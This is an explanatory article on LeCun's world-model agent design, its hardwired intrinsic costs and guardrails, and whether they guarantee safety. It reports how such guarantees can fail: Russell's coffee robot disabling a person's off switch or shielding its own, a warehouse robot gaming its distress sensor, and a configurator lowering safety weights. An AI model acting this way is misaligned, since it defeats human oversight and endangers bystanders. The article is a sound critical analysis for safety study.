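# Hardwired intrinsic costs as a safety guarantee for AI agents that plan with world models

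## How an agent with a world model and a fixed cost decides what to do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents have a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. They use it to compare courses of action before trying any of them. To choose between them, the agent also needs a measure of which predicted futures are better. In one family of designs, that measure is a cost, a number that is high for bad states and low for good ones, and the agent picks the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost.

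Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He divided the cost into two parts. Engineers code one part, which training never changes, and the agent learns the other from experience. LeCun likens the fixed part to pain, hunger and other animal drives, and he believes that agents of this kind can be safe and steerable. Other researchers doubt it, and much of the disagreement is about details of the mechanism, particularly what the fixed part takes as input and how heavily it is weighted relative to the rest of the sum.

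### The modules

A warehouse robot, for example, might carry crates from the shelves to a loading dock. Its perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the present situation. This estimate is a latent state, the list of numbers in which a world model encodes a situation. LeCun favours a type of world model that he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the next latent state rather than every pixel of the next image. For the robot, a worker's position in the aisle matters far more than the pattern on the worker's jacket. The world model also fills in what the sensors miss, such as the part of a pallet hidden behind a shelf.

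The actor module proposes sequences of actions and searches for better ones. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs. The configurator sets up all the other modules for each task. If the agent were ordered to bring a specific crate to a specific dock, the configurator would direct perception towards crates and aisles, adapt the world model to driving and lifting, and set the weight of each part of the cost. Because the configurator must adapt a single world model to each task, the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

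The last module computes the cost, a single number that LeCun also calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. It has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in code, scores how bad a state is. The critic is a trainable module that predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state.

### The formula and its weights

Each part of the cost is itself a weighted sum. In the notation of the 2022 paper, where *s* is a state:

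C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC stands for intrinsic cost and TC for trainable cost, which is the critic. Each term contributes one drive, and the weights u and v determine how the agent trades one drive against another.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three fixed terms. IC₁ rises as the battery runs low, IC₂ rises when something presses too hard on the robot's arm or bumper, and IC₃ rises when a person nearby is in distress. All three correspond to items on LeCun's list of suggested drives for robots, which includes low energy reserves, force overloads and finding human pain unpleasant. The list also includes heat, dangerous chemicals, praise from people, and curiosity, which would push the agent into situations that its world model has not yet learned to predict.

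LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, since otherwise the agent's behaviour might collapse or drift towards the bad. But the configurator sets the weights, both u and v, so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. Changing u₃ can therefore raise or lower the influence of IC₃ on a decision, even though the code of IC₃ stays the same. LeCun recommends that the configurator adjust only a few weights in the intrinsic cost, because complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The formula, however, sets no minimum for any weight. An online commentary, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, adds that people could change the agent's motives after it is built only through the configurator, so the configurator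 gives operators control but also makes the drives less fixed.

The March 2024 lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) separate the task from the safety terms more sharply. The task objective measures how far the agent is from its goal and applies to the final state. Guardrail objectives are immutable terms meant to rule out harmful plans, and the agent counts them at every predicted state along the way.

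### One planning cycle

The robot stands at the head of an aisle with a crate. Halfway down, a worker kneels on the floor taping up a box. The cycle begins when the perception module encodes this scene as a latent state, s[0]. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions, which are to enter the aisle (a[0]), squeeze past the worker (a[1]), and roll on to the dock (a[2]). Before the robot moves, the world model computes the next state, s[1], from s[0] and a[0], then s[2] from s[1] and a[1], and so on to the end of the plan.

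The cost module then scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores. For a three-step plan, the total is C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + C(s[3]). The actor looks for a sequence of actions with a lower total. Since LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a slight change to each action would affect the total, then shift all the actions in the direction that lowers it. This works for continuous choices such as speed and steering angle. For choices between separate options, such as two aisles, the actor can use other search methods, such as a tree search that drops high-cost branches.

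In this example, the search leaves two candidate routes, the direct one past the worker and a detour through the next aisle. The configurator has set the weights, and the critic supplies one task term, which stays high until the crate is at the dock. Each term scores a state from 0 to 10, and the table gives the sum of the three scores.

| Term | Weight | Past the worker | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
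| Low battery | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Excessive contact force | 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Nearby person's distress | 3 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 |
| Crate not yet at the dock (critic) | 1 | 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 |
| Weighted total | | 3 + 2 + 15 + 9 = 29 | 6 + 0 + 0 + 17 = 23 |

The detour uses more charge and delivers the crate later, but its total cost is six points lower, almost entirely because of the distress term. The robot then carries out only the first action of that plan, which is to back out of the aisle. It looks again, stores the new state with its cost, and makes a new plan. If the worker has got up and left by then, the direct route may have the lower cost.

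Engineers have long known this loop as model-predictive control with a receding horizon. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say the main novelty is the world model, which the agent learns instead of having engineers write it, as they would in classical control.

A real warehouse is less predictable than the table suggests, and the design allows the world model to produce several possible futures for one plan. Suppose the worker has an even chance of moving aside in time, in which case the direct route causes no contact or distress and costs only 12. The direct route's average cost is then 20.5, which is lower than the detour's, but its worst-case cost is still 29, which is higher. LeCun mentions minimising the average, or a combination of average and variance, and the 2024 slides add planning for the worst case. The choice among these rules can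 change which route the robot takes, even if every cost term and weight stays the same.

Planning in this way is slow, so the design includes a second mode in which a policy module maps the current state directly to an action. The agent trains the policy to imitate the planner's choices. In this mode, the agent chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A fixed cost would therefore shape its behaviour only indirectly, through the plans from which the policy learned. A robot that had practised the direct route a thousand times in empty aisles might turn into an occupied aisle without first computing the cost of doing so.

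### How the critic learns

A three-step plan says nothing about a battery that will run flat in half an hour. The critic exists partly to cover that gap, since running the world model far into the future is expensive. During planning the agent stores triplets in its short-term memory: a time, the state at that time, and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, it retrieves an earlier state together with the intrinsic cost recorded some interval *d* later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

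(IC(s[t + d]) − TC(s[t]))²

Suppose the robot was in a remote aisle at a quarter charge, with the battery term at 1, and half an hour later the term was 8. If the critic predicted 2 for the earlier state, the squared error is 36, and training moves the prediction towards 8. After enough such cases, the critic assigns a high cost to being far from the charger on a quarter charge, so the agent is less likely to choose short plans that end there. LeCun notes that more elaborate versions could predict the expected sum of future costs, with distant costs counting less. The stored states may be ones the agent perceived or only imagined, so errors in the world model can affect the critic's predictions.

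The critic also lets the configurator direct the agent towards a subgoal, using a learned cost term. LeCun's example is a term for whether a nut is set on a screw, and the task term in the table is of the same kind. A good part of what the agent minimises is therefore learned, even though the engineers have fixed the rest.

Nobody appears to have built the full cost module, with hardwired drives, a critic trained on them and a configurator that sets the weights. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the position paper, listed the training of the critic and the construction of the configurator among the matters still to be defined. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a world model so that the distance between two latent states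 approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, which improved planning on simple control tasks. This distance performs part of the critic's function, though for reaching goals rather than satisfying drives. The nearest successor to the configurator is a central controller, so far only sketched, that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik describe in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026). It would switch an agent between modes of learning and supply its internal rewards, but they write that AI still lacks a single architecture combining these functions.

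### Cost, reward and proxy

Most research on agents that learn by trial and error uses reward, which the agent maximises. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so an agent that prefers a total cost of 23 to one of 29 makes the same choice as an agent that prefers a reward of −23 to one of −29. LeCun notes this equivalence but stresses a difference in where the number comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent has to act to find out what it is. In his design, the agent contains the cost function and can apply it to predicted states. This avoids many trials, some of them dangerous. It does not make the function easier to write correctly, so past cases in which reward functions made agents behave in unintended ways are relevant to fixed costs too.

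Trouble usually arises because a machine cannot directly measure the quantity the designers care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The robot's force term barely needs a proxy, because a sensor can measure force fairly directly. The battery term relies on an estimate of remaining charge, which is usually good but may be poor in an old battery. No instrument measures distress, so a usable IC₃ would have to rely on signs such as a raised voice, a grimace or a sudden recoil. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot would be doing this if it kept IC₃ low by always approaching people from behind, where its camera cannot see their faces.

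Dupoux and colleagues note that evolution selected animals for reproduction, but that proxies such as play and exploration drive their daily behaviour. These proxies can fail when they no longer match the environment, and the researchers warn that artificial agents with similar internal signals may be vulnerable in the same way.

### When a fixed cost binds

A fixed cost can serve as a guarantee only if nobody has rewritten it, other terms in the agent's objective cannot outweigh it, and it still measures what its designers meant. Immutable code secures only the first of these conditions, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

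Suppose the warehouse operator finds that IC₃ responds poorly to people in a new type of helmet and loads an improved version through a maintenance port. The cost has now been changed, although the new term detects distress at least as well as the old one and carries just as much force in every decision. The robot behaves well that afternoon, but its good behaviour now depends on who has access to the port and what they load next. A cruder edit, such as making IC₃ return zero, would also destroy faithfulness.

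A cost no longer determines the agent's choice when the other terms in the sum grow too large or its own weight becomes too small. Suppose a lorry is waiting and the configurator doubles the weight of the task term from 1 to 2. The route past the worker now costs 38 and the detour 40, so the robot drives past the worker. Lowering the weight on distress from 3 to 1 instead has the same effect, with totals of 19 and 23. In both cases, the code of IC₃ is unchanged and its forecast of the worker's distress is accurate, but the robot still drives past.

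Larger safety weights make this rarer but do not exclude it, since a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh any finite penalty. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Shield* that, for robot planners, replacing hard constraints with finite penalties does not guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints. Their planner, which parks simulated vehicles using a JEPA world model, gives zero weight to any candidate plan whose predicted path breaks a limit. It then checks the final plan again, because that plan is an average of good candidates, and averaging a path to the left of a pillar with one to the right can produce a path that hits the pillar. On a tractor-trailer task, the planner was unsafe in 34.4% of trials without this shield and in none with it.

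Hard limits sometimes rule out every candidate plan. Kim and colleagues keep a backup manoeuvre ready for this situation, which is to stop the vehicle. A warehouse robot that refused every plan with any predicted distress might spend much of a busy shift standing still, and its operators would be under pressure to relax the limit. Another approach would be to fix the rule that sets the weights. Dupoux and colleagues propose hardwiring the core of their controller for the agent's lifetime, but they would find its settings through simulated evolution rather than write them by hand. Fixing the controller would therefore not by itself show that it gives safety enough weight.

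Faithfulness can fail even where the engineers have closed both of these gaps. Suppose IC₃ is the original code and the robot rejects any plan in which IC₃ exceeds 2. IC₃ relies on faces and voices, but the worker in the aisle is wearing a respirator and ear defenders. The worker is as frightened as before by a loaded machine squeezing past, yet IC₃ is zero at every predicted state. The plan for the direct route is therefore within the limit, its total falls from 29 to 14, and the robot takes it. A stricter limit or a heavier weight would make no difference, because IC₃ would still be zero.

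## The case that hardwired costs make an agent safe

LeCun expects designers to overlook cases like the worker in the respirator. He thinks they can correct such mistakes, as engineers in other fields do, and that far less can go wrong with the architecture than his critics fear. In the 2024 slides, he concluded that guardrail objectives can make agents "safe by construction". His reasons are that the agent can act only by minimising its cost, that the guardrails apply to every plan it considers, that a fixed cost cannot drift, and that being intelligent does not make an agent want to dominate.

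### Checking each plan before acting

The agent chooses plans only to lower its cost, so in LeCun's view it cannot abandon its objectives for aims of its own. If leaving the building lowers none of the warehouse robot's cost terms, improving its planner will not make it more inclined to leave.

LeCun also considers an objective easier to write than a complete set of behaviours. In 2022, he listed four ways to give an agent its behaviour: programming a response to each condition, writing an objective, training the agent to copy an expert, and having it infer the objective behind an expert's actions. Programmed responses fail when conditions change. A robot programmed to turn left at every blocked aisle may drive into the next obstruction. If it had a cost for collisions instead, it could look for another way round.

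LeCun most often contrasts his design with large language models, which developers train to predict text and then fine-tune on examples of good answers. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the weakness he sees in this method, which is that developers can cover the common questions, but a long tail of other prompts always remains outside the training set, and the model may answer those with nonsense. A planner does not need an example of each situation. If a child on a scooter rides into the warehouse, which never happened during the robot's training, the robot can still predict that its present course ends in a collision, and the guardrail terms then raise the cost of that course.

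LeCun has kept to this argument at AMI Labs, the company he set up after leaving Meta. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his view that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In his slides for that lecture, *World Models* (2026), LeCun gives each of several levels of planning its own guardrails, so the agent checks both the overall route and the individual steps. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level plans the journey to the airport and the flight, while the lower level plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi.

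In 2024, LeCun made the stronger claim that no amount of fine-tuning could make language models reliable. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models that check and correct their own work violate the second assumption, and LeCun has since softened the contrast. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also exempted mathematics and software from his complaint that current AI only replays human knowledge.

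A planner still has the advantage of applying its guardrails to the situation in front of it, but this helps only if the world model predicts that situation well enough. The child on the scooter is as new to the world model as to any other learned component, and in 2024 LeCun still listed preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the problems to solve. The argument also covers only planned actions, because the cost plays no part in choosing an action when the agent acts from its trained policy.

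Fixing the cost also keeps training from changing the agent's objectives. LeCun does not spell out how a trainable cost would lead to the collapse or drift he warns of, but the simplest route is through the cost function itself. If training can lower the agent's cost by adjusting that function, it can make the distress term always return zero, leaving the robot with nothing to avoid. LeCun (2023) gave the remedy in a July 2023 lecture at MIT, where he defined the guardrail objective as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

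### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019, four years before that lecture, LeCun had defended a rather different position. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence no more produces such a drive "than horns do". LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and several well-known researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

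The main objection concerned instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals tend to find the same things useful, such as resources, survival and freedom from interference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated it with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

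LeCun gave five replies:

- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

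He relied most on the second reply. He said that building such a robot without safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. To see why his point has force, suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. Pressing the button then gains the robot 0.1, so the incentive that Russell described is real, but any penalty above 0.1 for harming a person outweighs it.

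However, the safeguard has to cover the right actions. Zador suggested that a powerful robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. If building the shield carries an effort penalty of 0.05, the robot still comes out 0.05 ahead, and the penalty for harming people never applies. The designers could add a penalty for shields, but the robot might then do better by hiding. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one at a time, and that commercial pressure will push companies to sell systems before the list is good enough.

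LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but not social and do not seek to dominate. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence can exist without a desire for power. It is less relevant to the coffee robot, which has no such desire either. The cost formula that LeCun published three years later also doesn't give subgoals less weight, since disabling an off switch counts for exactly as much as it lowers the total predicted cost.

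The two men then argued over Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a powerful system had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable, because people in business and government constantly revise incentives that turn out to have bad effects. As common ground, he proposed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objective functions and must do so when bad effects emerge. He also wanted people to be able to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as they bring up children.

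Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that the disagreement was partly about acceptable risk. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing misaligned objectives, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure when humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio worried that stronger agents can exploit flaws in an objective more easily and do more damage with them, which leaves people less time to react. LeCun's confidence depends heavily on people having that time, because he proposes correcting objectives after problems appear.

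### Who may change the cost

In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that AI systems would be easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". Three years later, he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be impossible to change, whether by learning or from outside. Read literally, this rules out the direct modification that he had said would make AI systems easier to control.

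One way to reconcile these positions is to leave the fixed core alone and make corrections in the trainable part of the cost, as LeCun already wanted in 2019. But the basic critic learns only from the intrinsic cost, so if the engineers forgot to include distress there, the critic would not learn about it from its training data. LeCun does allow for a critic term that the agent infers from watching an expert, and people could use this to teach the agent about distress. But a term learned this way can also drift, which is the danger that immutability was supposed to remove.

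The other way is to treat the cost as immutable only while the agent is running and let engineers revise it between versions. This fits better with LeCun's comparisons to engineering and law. In 2024, he said that solving the alignment problem would take trial and error, with tests in sandboxes (closed environments where mistakes do little harm), and that societies already design objectives for people and companies by making laws. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in 2025 he compared the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. 박 reports that he went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. That month he also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents behind July's break-in at the AI platform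 Hugging Face had done what people asked of them.

Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study crashes and manufacturers could change the next design. If agents become safe in the same way, immutability protects a cost from the agent's own learning, but safety still depends on engineers finding the flaw and replacing the code in time. It also depends on who else can change the code. In the 2024 slides, LeCun wanted AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrail objectives, while different groups fine-tuned the models to suit their interests. Anyone who can edit a copy of such a platform can also delete its guardrails. LeCun's answer to misuse was that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down hostile systems. This defence may work, but it doesn't make the agents themselves safe by construction.

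### Submission to humans and maternal instincts

In August 2025, LeCun named the two guardrails he considers most important, in reply to Hinton's proposal that developers give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton expects AI to surpass human intelligence and become power-hungry enough to threaten people. At a conference in Las Vegas, he argued that trying to keep such machines subservient will not work (Fortune, 2025). He suggested a mother and her baby as a better model, because a mother is more intelligent than her baby and still lets its needs guide her.

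LeCun called Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts a simplified version of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he proposed to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, but he said agents would also need many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his examples, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Like Hinton, he pointed to parental care as a drive that evolution has hardwired, and he noted that it also leads people and many animals to protect helpless creatures of other species.

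Both proposals build in concern for people, but they differ over who is in charge. LeCun wants people to be in command. *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, by Harrison Dupré, describes Twitter posts in which LeCun observed that most people have no trouble leading others who are smarter than they are. He told Manyika that scientists will direct AI systems much as a supervisor directs doctoral students, and that even if the systems are better at research, "we will still be their boss". The comparison suggests that people can direct systems smarter than they are, but it takes obedience for granted. Human staff usually share many of their employer's interests and have laws and careers to think about, whereas an agent would have only the reasons that its designers put into its intrinsic cost.

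Hinton's approach gives up human command of AI in return for AI that cares for people. 21stCenTech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”* quotes an interview in which he contrasts AI mothers with AI assistants, whom people can dismiss: "You can't fire your mother, thankfully." The difference matters most when the designers have made a mistake. If LeCun's submission term works, operators can stop an agent whose empathy term is faulty. They might not be able to stop an AI mother with a mistaken idea of what is good for them. But submission gives little protection against a bad order. If a careless manager told the warehouse robot to keep moving while a worker lay injured in the aisle, the submission term would raise the cost of stopping and the empathy term would raise the cost of going on. LeCun's post names both guardrails but gives no rule for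 ranking them, and in a weighted sum the weights would determine which one prevailed.

### Penalties and hard constraints

The 2022 cost is a sum, so a guardrail in it works as a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and three plans each gain 10. The table shows what two kinds of planner would do with these plans if the world model correctly predicts the chance of a breach.

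| Plan | Chance of breach | Penalty for a breach | Expected net gain | Penalty planner | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Chooses it | Rejects it |
| B | Certain | 100 | 10 − 100 = −90 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| C | 5 per cent | 100 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Chooses it | Rejects it |

Raising the penalty from 6 to 100 prevents the deliberate breach but not the gamble. In general, a planner that averages over outcomes accepts any plan whose gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of a breach. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, it accepts risks up to 10 per cent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that limit to 1 per cent, but a task worth 100 raises it back to 10 per cent. Small risks also add up. If the robot carries out twenty plans like C and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 64 per cent.

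A safety guarantee depends on the difference between a cost that is added to other terms and a hard constraint, which rules out a plan no matter how much it gains. LeCun's language has moved towards hard constraints. His 2022 paper adds all the terms together and uses constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation almost interchangeably, and the MIT slides still describe the guardrail as part of the objective. By 2025 he was writing of actions "subject to guardrails", and in April 2026 he described guardrail objectives as the means to "implement safety constraints". However, the diagram on a neighbouring slide still labels them guardrail costs, and he has given no new formula to replace the sum.

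Mathematically, a constraint behaves like an infinite penalty. Multiplying infinity by any positive weight leaves it infinite, so no trade-off can weaken the penalty. But LeCun's preferred search method follows the slope of the cost towards better plans, and an infinite penalty has no useful slope to follow. A planner would therefore need a separate test for whether a plan breaches the constraint, like the one Kim and colleagues built for parking vehicles.

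Such a test relies on the world model. If the model predicts no danger from plan C, the constraint allows it, and the 5 per cent risk remains. If the model represents its uncertainty accurately, a zero-tolerance rule may exclude every route, because someone could step out from behind any shelf. Even stopping, the fallback, is risky if the robot might be blocking a fire exit, so the designers have to accept some risk whatever they choose.

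They could instead permit any plan whose predicted chance of a breach is below a fixed limit. A limit of 0.1 per cent would exclude plan C and still let the robot work. But a robot that carried out 1,000 independent plans, each at that limit, would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach. Such a limit can still be good engineering, especially where a breach means a dented crate. It is not enough where a single breach would be a catastrophe, the case that worried Russell in 2019.

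### Whether the configurator undoes the fixed cost

The configurator can change how much the guardrail terms count, however the engineers write them. LeCun says little about how it would learn to set these weights, and the obvious training signals are risky. If the engineers train it on how many tasks the robot completes, it will learn to lower any safety weight that slows the work. If they train it to minimise the weighted intrinsic cost, the result may be worse. For the route past the worker in the earlier example, the three intrinsic terms add up to 20. Setting the weight on distress to zero reduces the total to 5 without making the worker any safer. Setting every weight to zero would reduce the total to zero whatever the robot did. The code of the intrinsic cost would not change, so it would still be immutable in LeCun's sense.

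The best reply is to hardwire the weights of the guardrail terms as well and let the configurator adjust only the others. The configurator has to set subgoals, but it can do that without controlling how much weight a person's distress gets. This would be a small change to the design, and it fits LeCun's advice to modulate only a few weights in the intrinsic cost.

Holding the guardrail weights fixed is not enough, because in the same example any task weight above 1.75 still sends the robot past the worker. The engineers would also have to cap the task weights, and a cap that works in this aisle may fail where the delay is longer or the worker is less visibly upset. Hard constraints avoid this problem if the configurator cannot switch them off or loosen their limits, because no task weight can outweigh them.

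Another gap is that the configurator also directs perception, so it affects what the guardrails receive as input. LeCun presents this as efficient because only a small part of a scene is relevant at any time. But if the configurator learned to attend to crates and ignore people, the distress term would have nothing to detect, however large its fixed weight. Engineers could prevent this by giving each guardrail its own input, such as a separate detector for people that the configurator cannot adjust.

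With these additions, the reply largely meets the objection to the configurator, but the people who write the cost have more work to do. LeCun gives wielding a dangerous tool as an example of a state with a high intrinsic cost. A kitchen robot has to hold a knife to chop onions, and a flexible configurator could lower that cost during the job. Once the weight is fixed, the engineers must write the exceptions into the term itself, including how close a person may stand and what the robot should do when a child runs in. Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, places the main difficulty of the whole proposal in the intrinsic cost module.

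## The case for costs that aim at a set point

The designer of an intrinsic cost has to decide what it measures and how much of that the agent should seek. The warehouse robot's battery cost could fall with every extra unit of charge, or it could be lowest at a set point of 80 per cent and rise on either side. Some researchers think a cost with a set point is safer, because an agent that has reached it gains nothing by acquiring more. They take the idea from homeostasis, in which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow limits.

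### Drive, and reward as a fall in drive

The mathematics comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a theory that they had first published in 2011. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₖ), one for each variable that the body regulates. The set point, H*, lists the values that the animal tries to hold. Drive, D, measures how far the internal state is from the set point:

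D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |hₖ* − hₖ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free. With n = 2 and m = 1, drive is simply the sum of the squared deviations, which is the version used in most of the examples below. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a reward that is positive when the agent moves towards the set point and negative when it moves away in either direction.

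Suppose the robot regulates only its charge and has a set point of 80 per cent. At 40 per cent, its drive is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. Charging to 80 per cent reduces the drive to zero and earns the robot 0.16. Charging further to 100 per cent raises the drive to 0.04, so the robot loses 0.04.

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
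| 40% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

This robot values each 20-point step less as it approaches the set point, whereas a robot that received a fixed reward per unit of charge would value all four steps equally.

Squaring also makes the robot cautious. Suppose it is at 80 per cent and can choose between a route that always uses 20 points of charge and a route that uses either none or 40, with even odds. Both use 20 points on average, but the expected drive is 0.04 for the steady route and 0.08 for the gamble. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to stay where its energy supply was steady and to avoid a place where the supply had the same average but varied more.

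Another simulation tested whether an agent that starts with no knowledge would reach a fatal internal state while learning. The agent started 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Among 100,000 such agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This is encouraging, but each action moved the internal state by only one unit, so an agent could always turn back after a mistake. A robot that can drain its battery on one long trip would have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

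### Why total reward has a ceiling

If an agent acts for T steps, its rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T₋₁₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎

The sum telescopes, because every drive value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels. Since drive cannot be negative, the total cannot exceed D₀, the drive at the start. A robot that starts at 40 per cent can earn at most 0.16, however long it runs or clever it becomes.

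The ceiling removes one common type of reward hacking. If designers rewarded the robot with 0.16 for each recharge and never penalized it for running down, it could accumulate reward without limit by repeatedly draining and refilling its battery. Under the homeostatic rule, it gains 0.16 when it recharges and loses 0.16 as the battery drains, so repeating the cycle adds nothing to its total reward.

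*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves that the ceiling also holds when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agents in that study have three needs, each starting 0.5 away from its ideal value, so no episode can yield more than 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from satisfying them. The proof limits how much reward an agent can get, but not how it gets it. When Metoyer gave the agents an action that reset their needs, most failed to learn their task.

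The ceiling also disappears if the agent gets another reward for the same action. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding an extra reward, T, for very palatable food, which the eater receives regardless of hunger. LeCun's suggested drives for robots include praise from people, which could have the same effect. Suppose staff praise the robot each time it takes on 20 points of charge, and the praise is worth 0.08. The step from 80 to 100 per cent now earns 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, so the robot fills its battery. With a squared drive, an extra reward T for each portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, which here is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, from 80 to 100 per cent. The robot can also run its battery down and recharge to get more praise, as often as staff will give it.

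The battery term in this example is unchanged, but it no longer determines when the robot stops charging. To prevent this, the designers would have to give praise a set point too, and it is hard to say how much praise is enough. LeCun's list includes both praise and curiosity, but Keramati and Gutkin leave open how their theory might extend to social rewards and novelty, which have no known regulatory system of this kind.

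### Discounting and LeCun's sum

The telescoping identity has an awkward consequence. If all rewards count equally, only the first and last states matter. A robot that charges at once and a robot that spends all day at 5 per cent before charging earn the same total. To make the agent care about the time in between, later rewards have to count for less. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The total becomes

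(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ now appears with −1 in the first reward and +γ in the second, which together make −(1 − γ). The same happens to every later drive, with further factors of γ. Collecting the terms for an agent that runs indefinitely gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering the sum in the last bracket, the discounted future drive. Maximising discounted homeostatic reward is therefore the same as minimising discounted future drive. With γ = 0.9, for example, charging immediately from 40 to 80 per cent earns a reward of 0.16, while waiting two steps before charging earns 0.81 × 0.16, or about 0.13.

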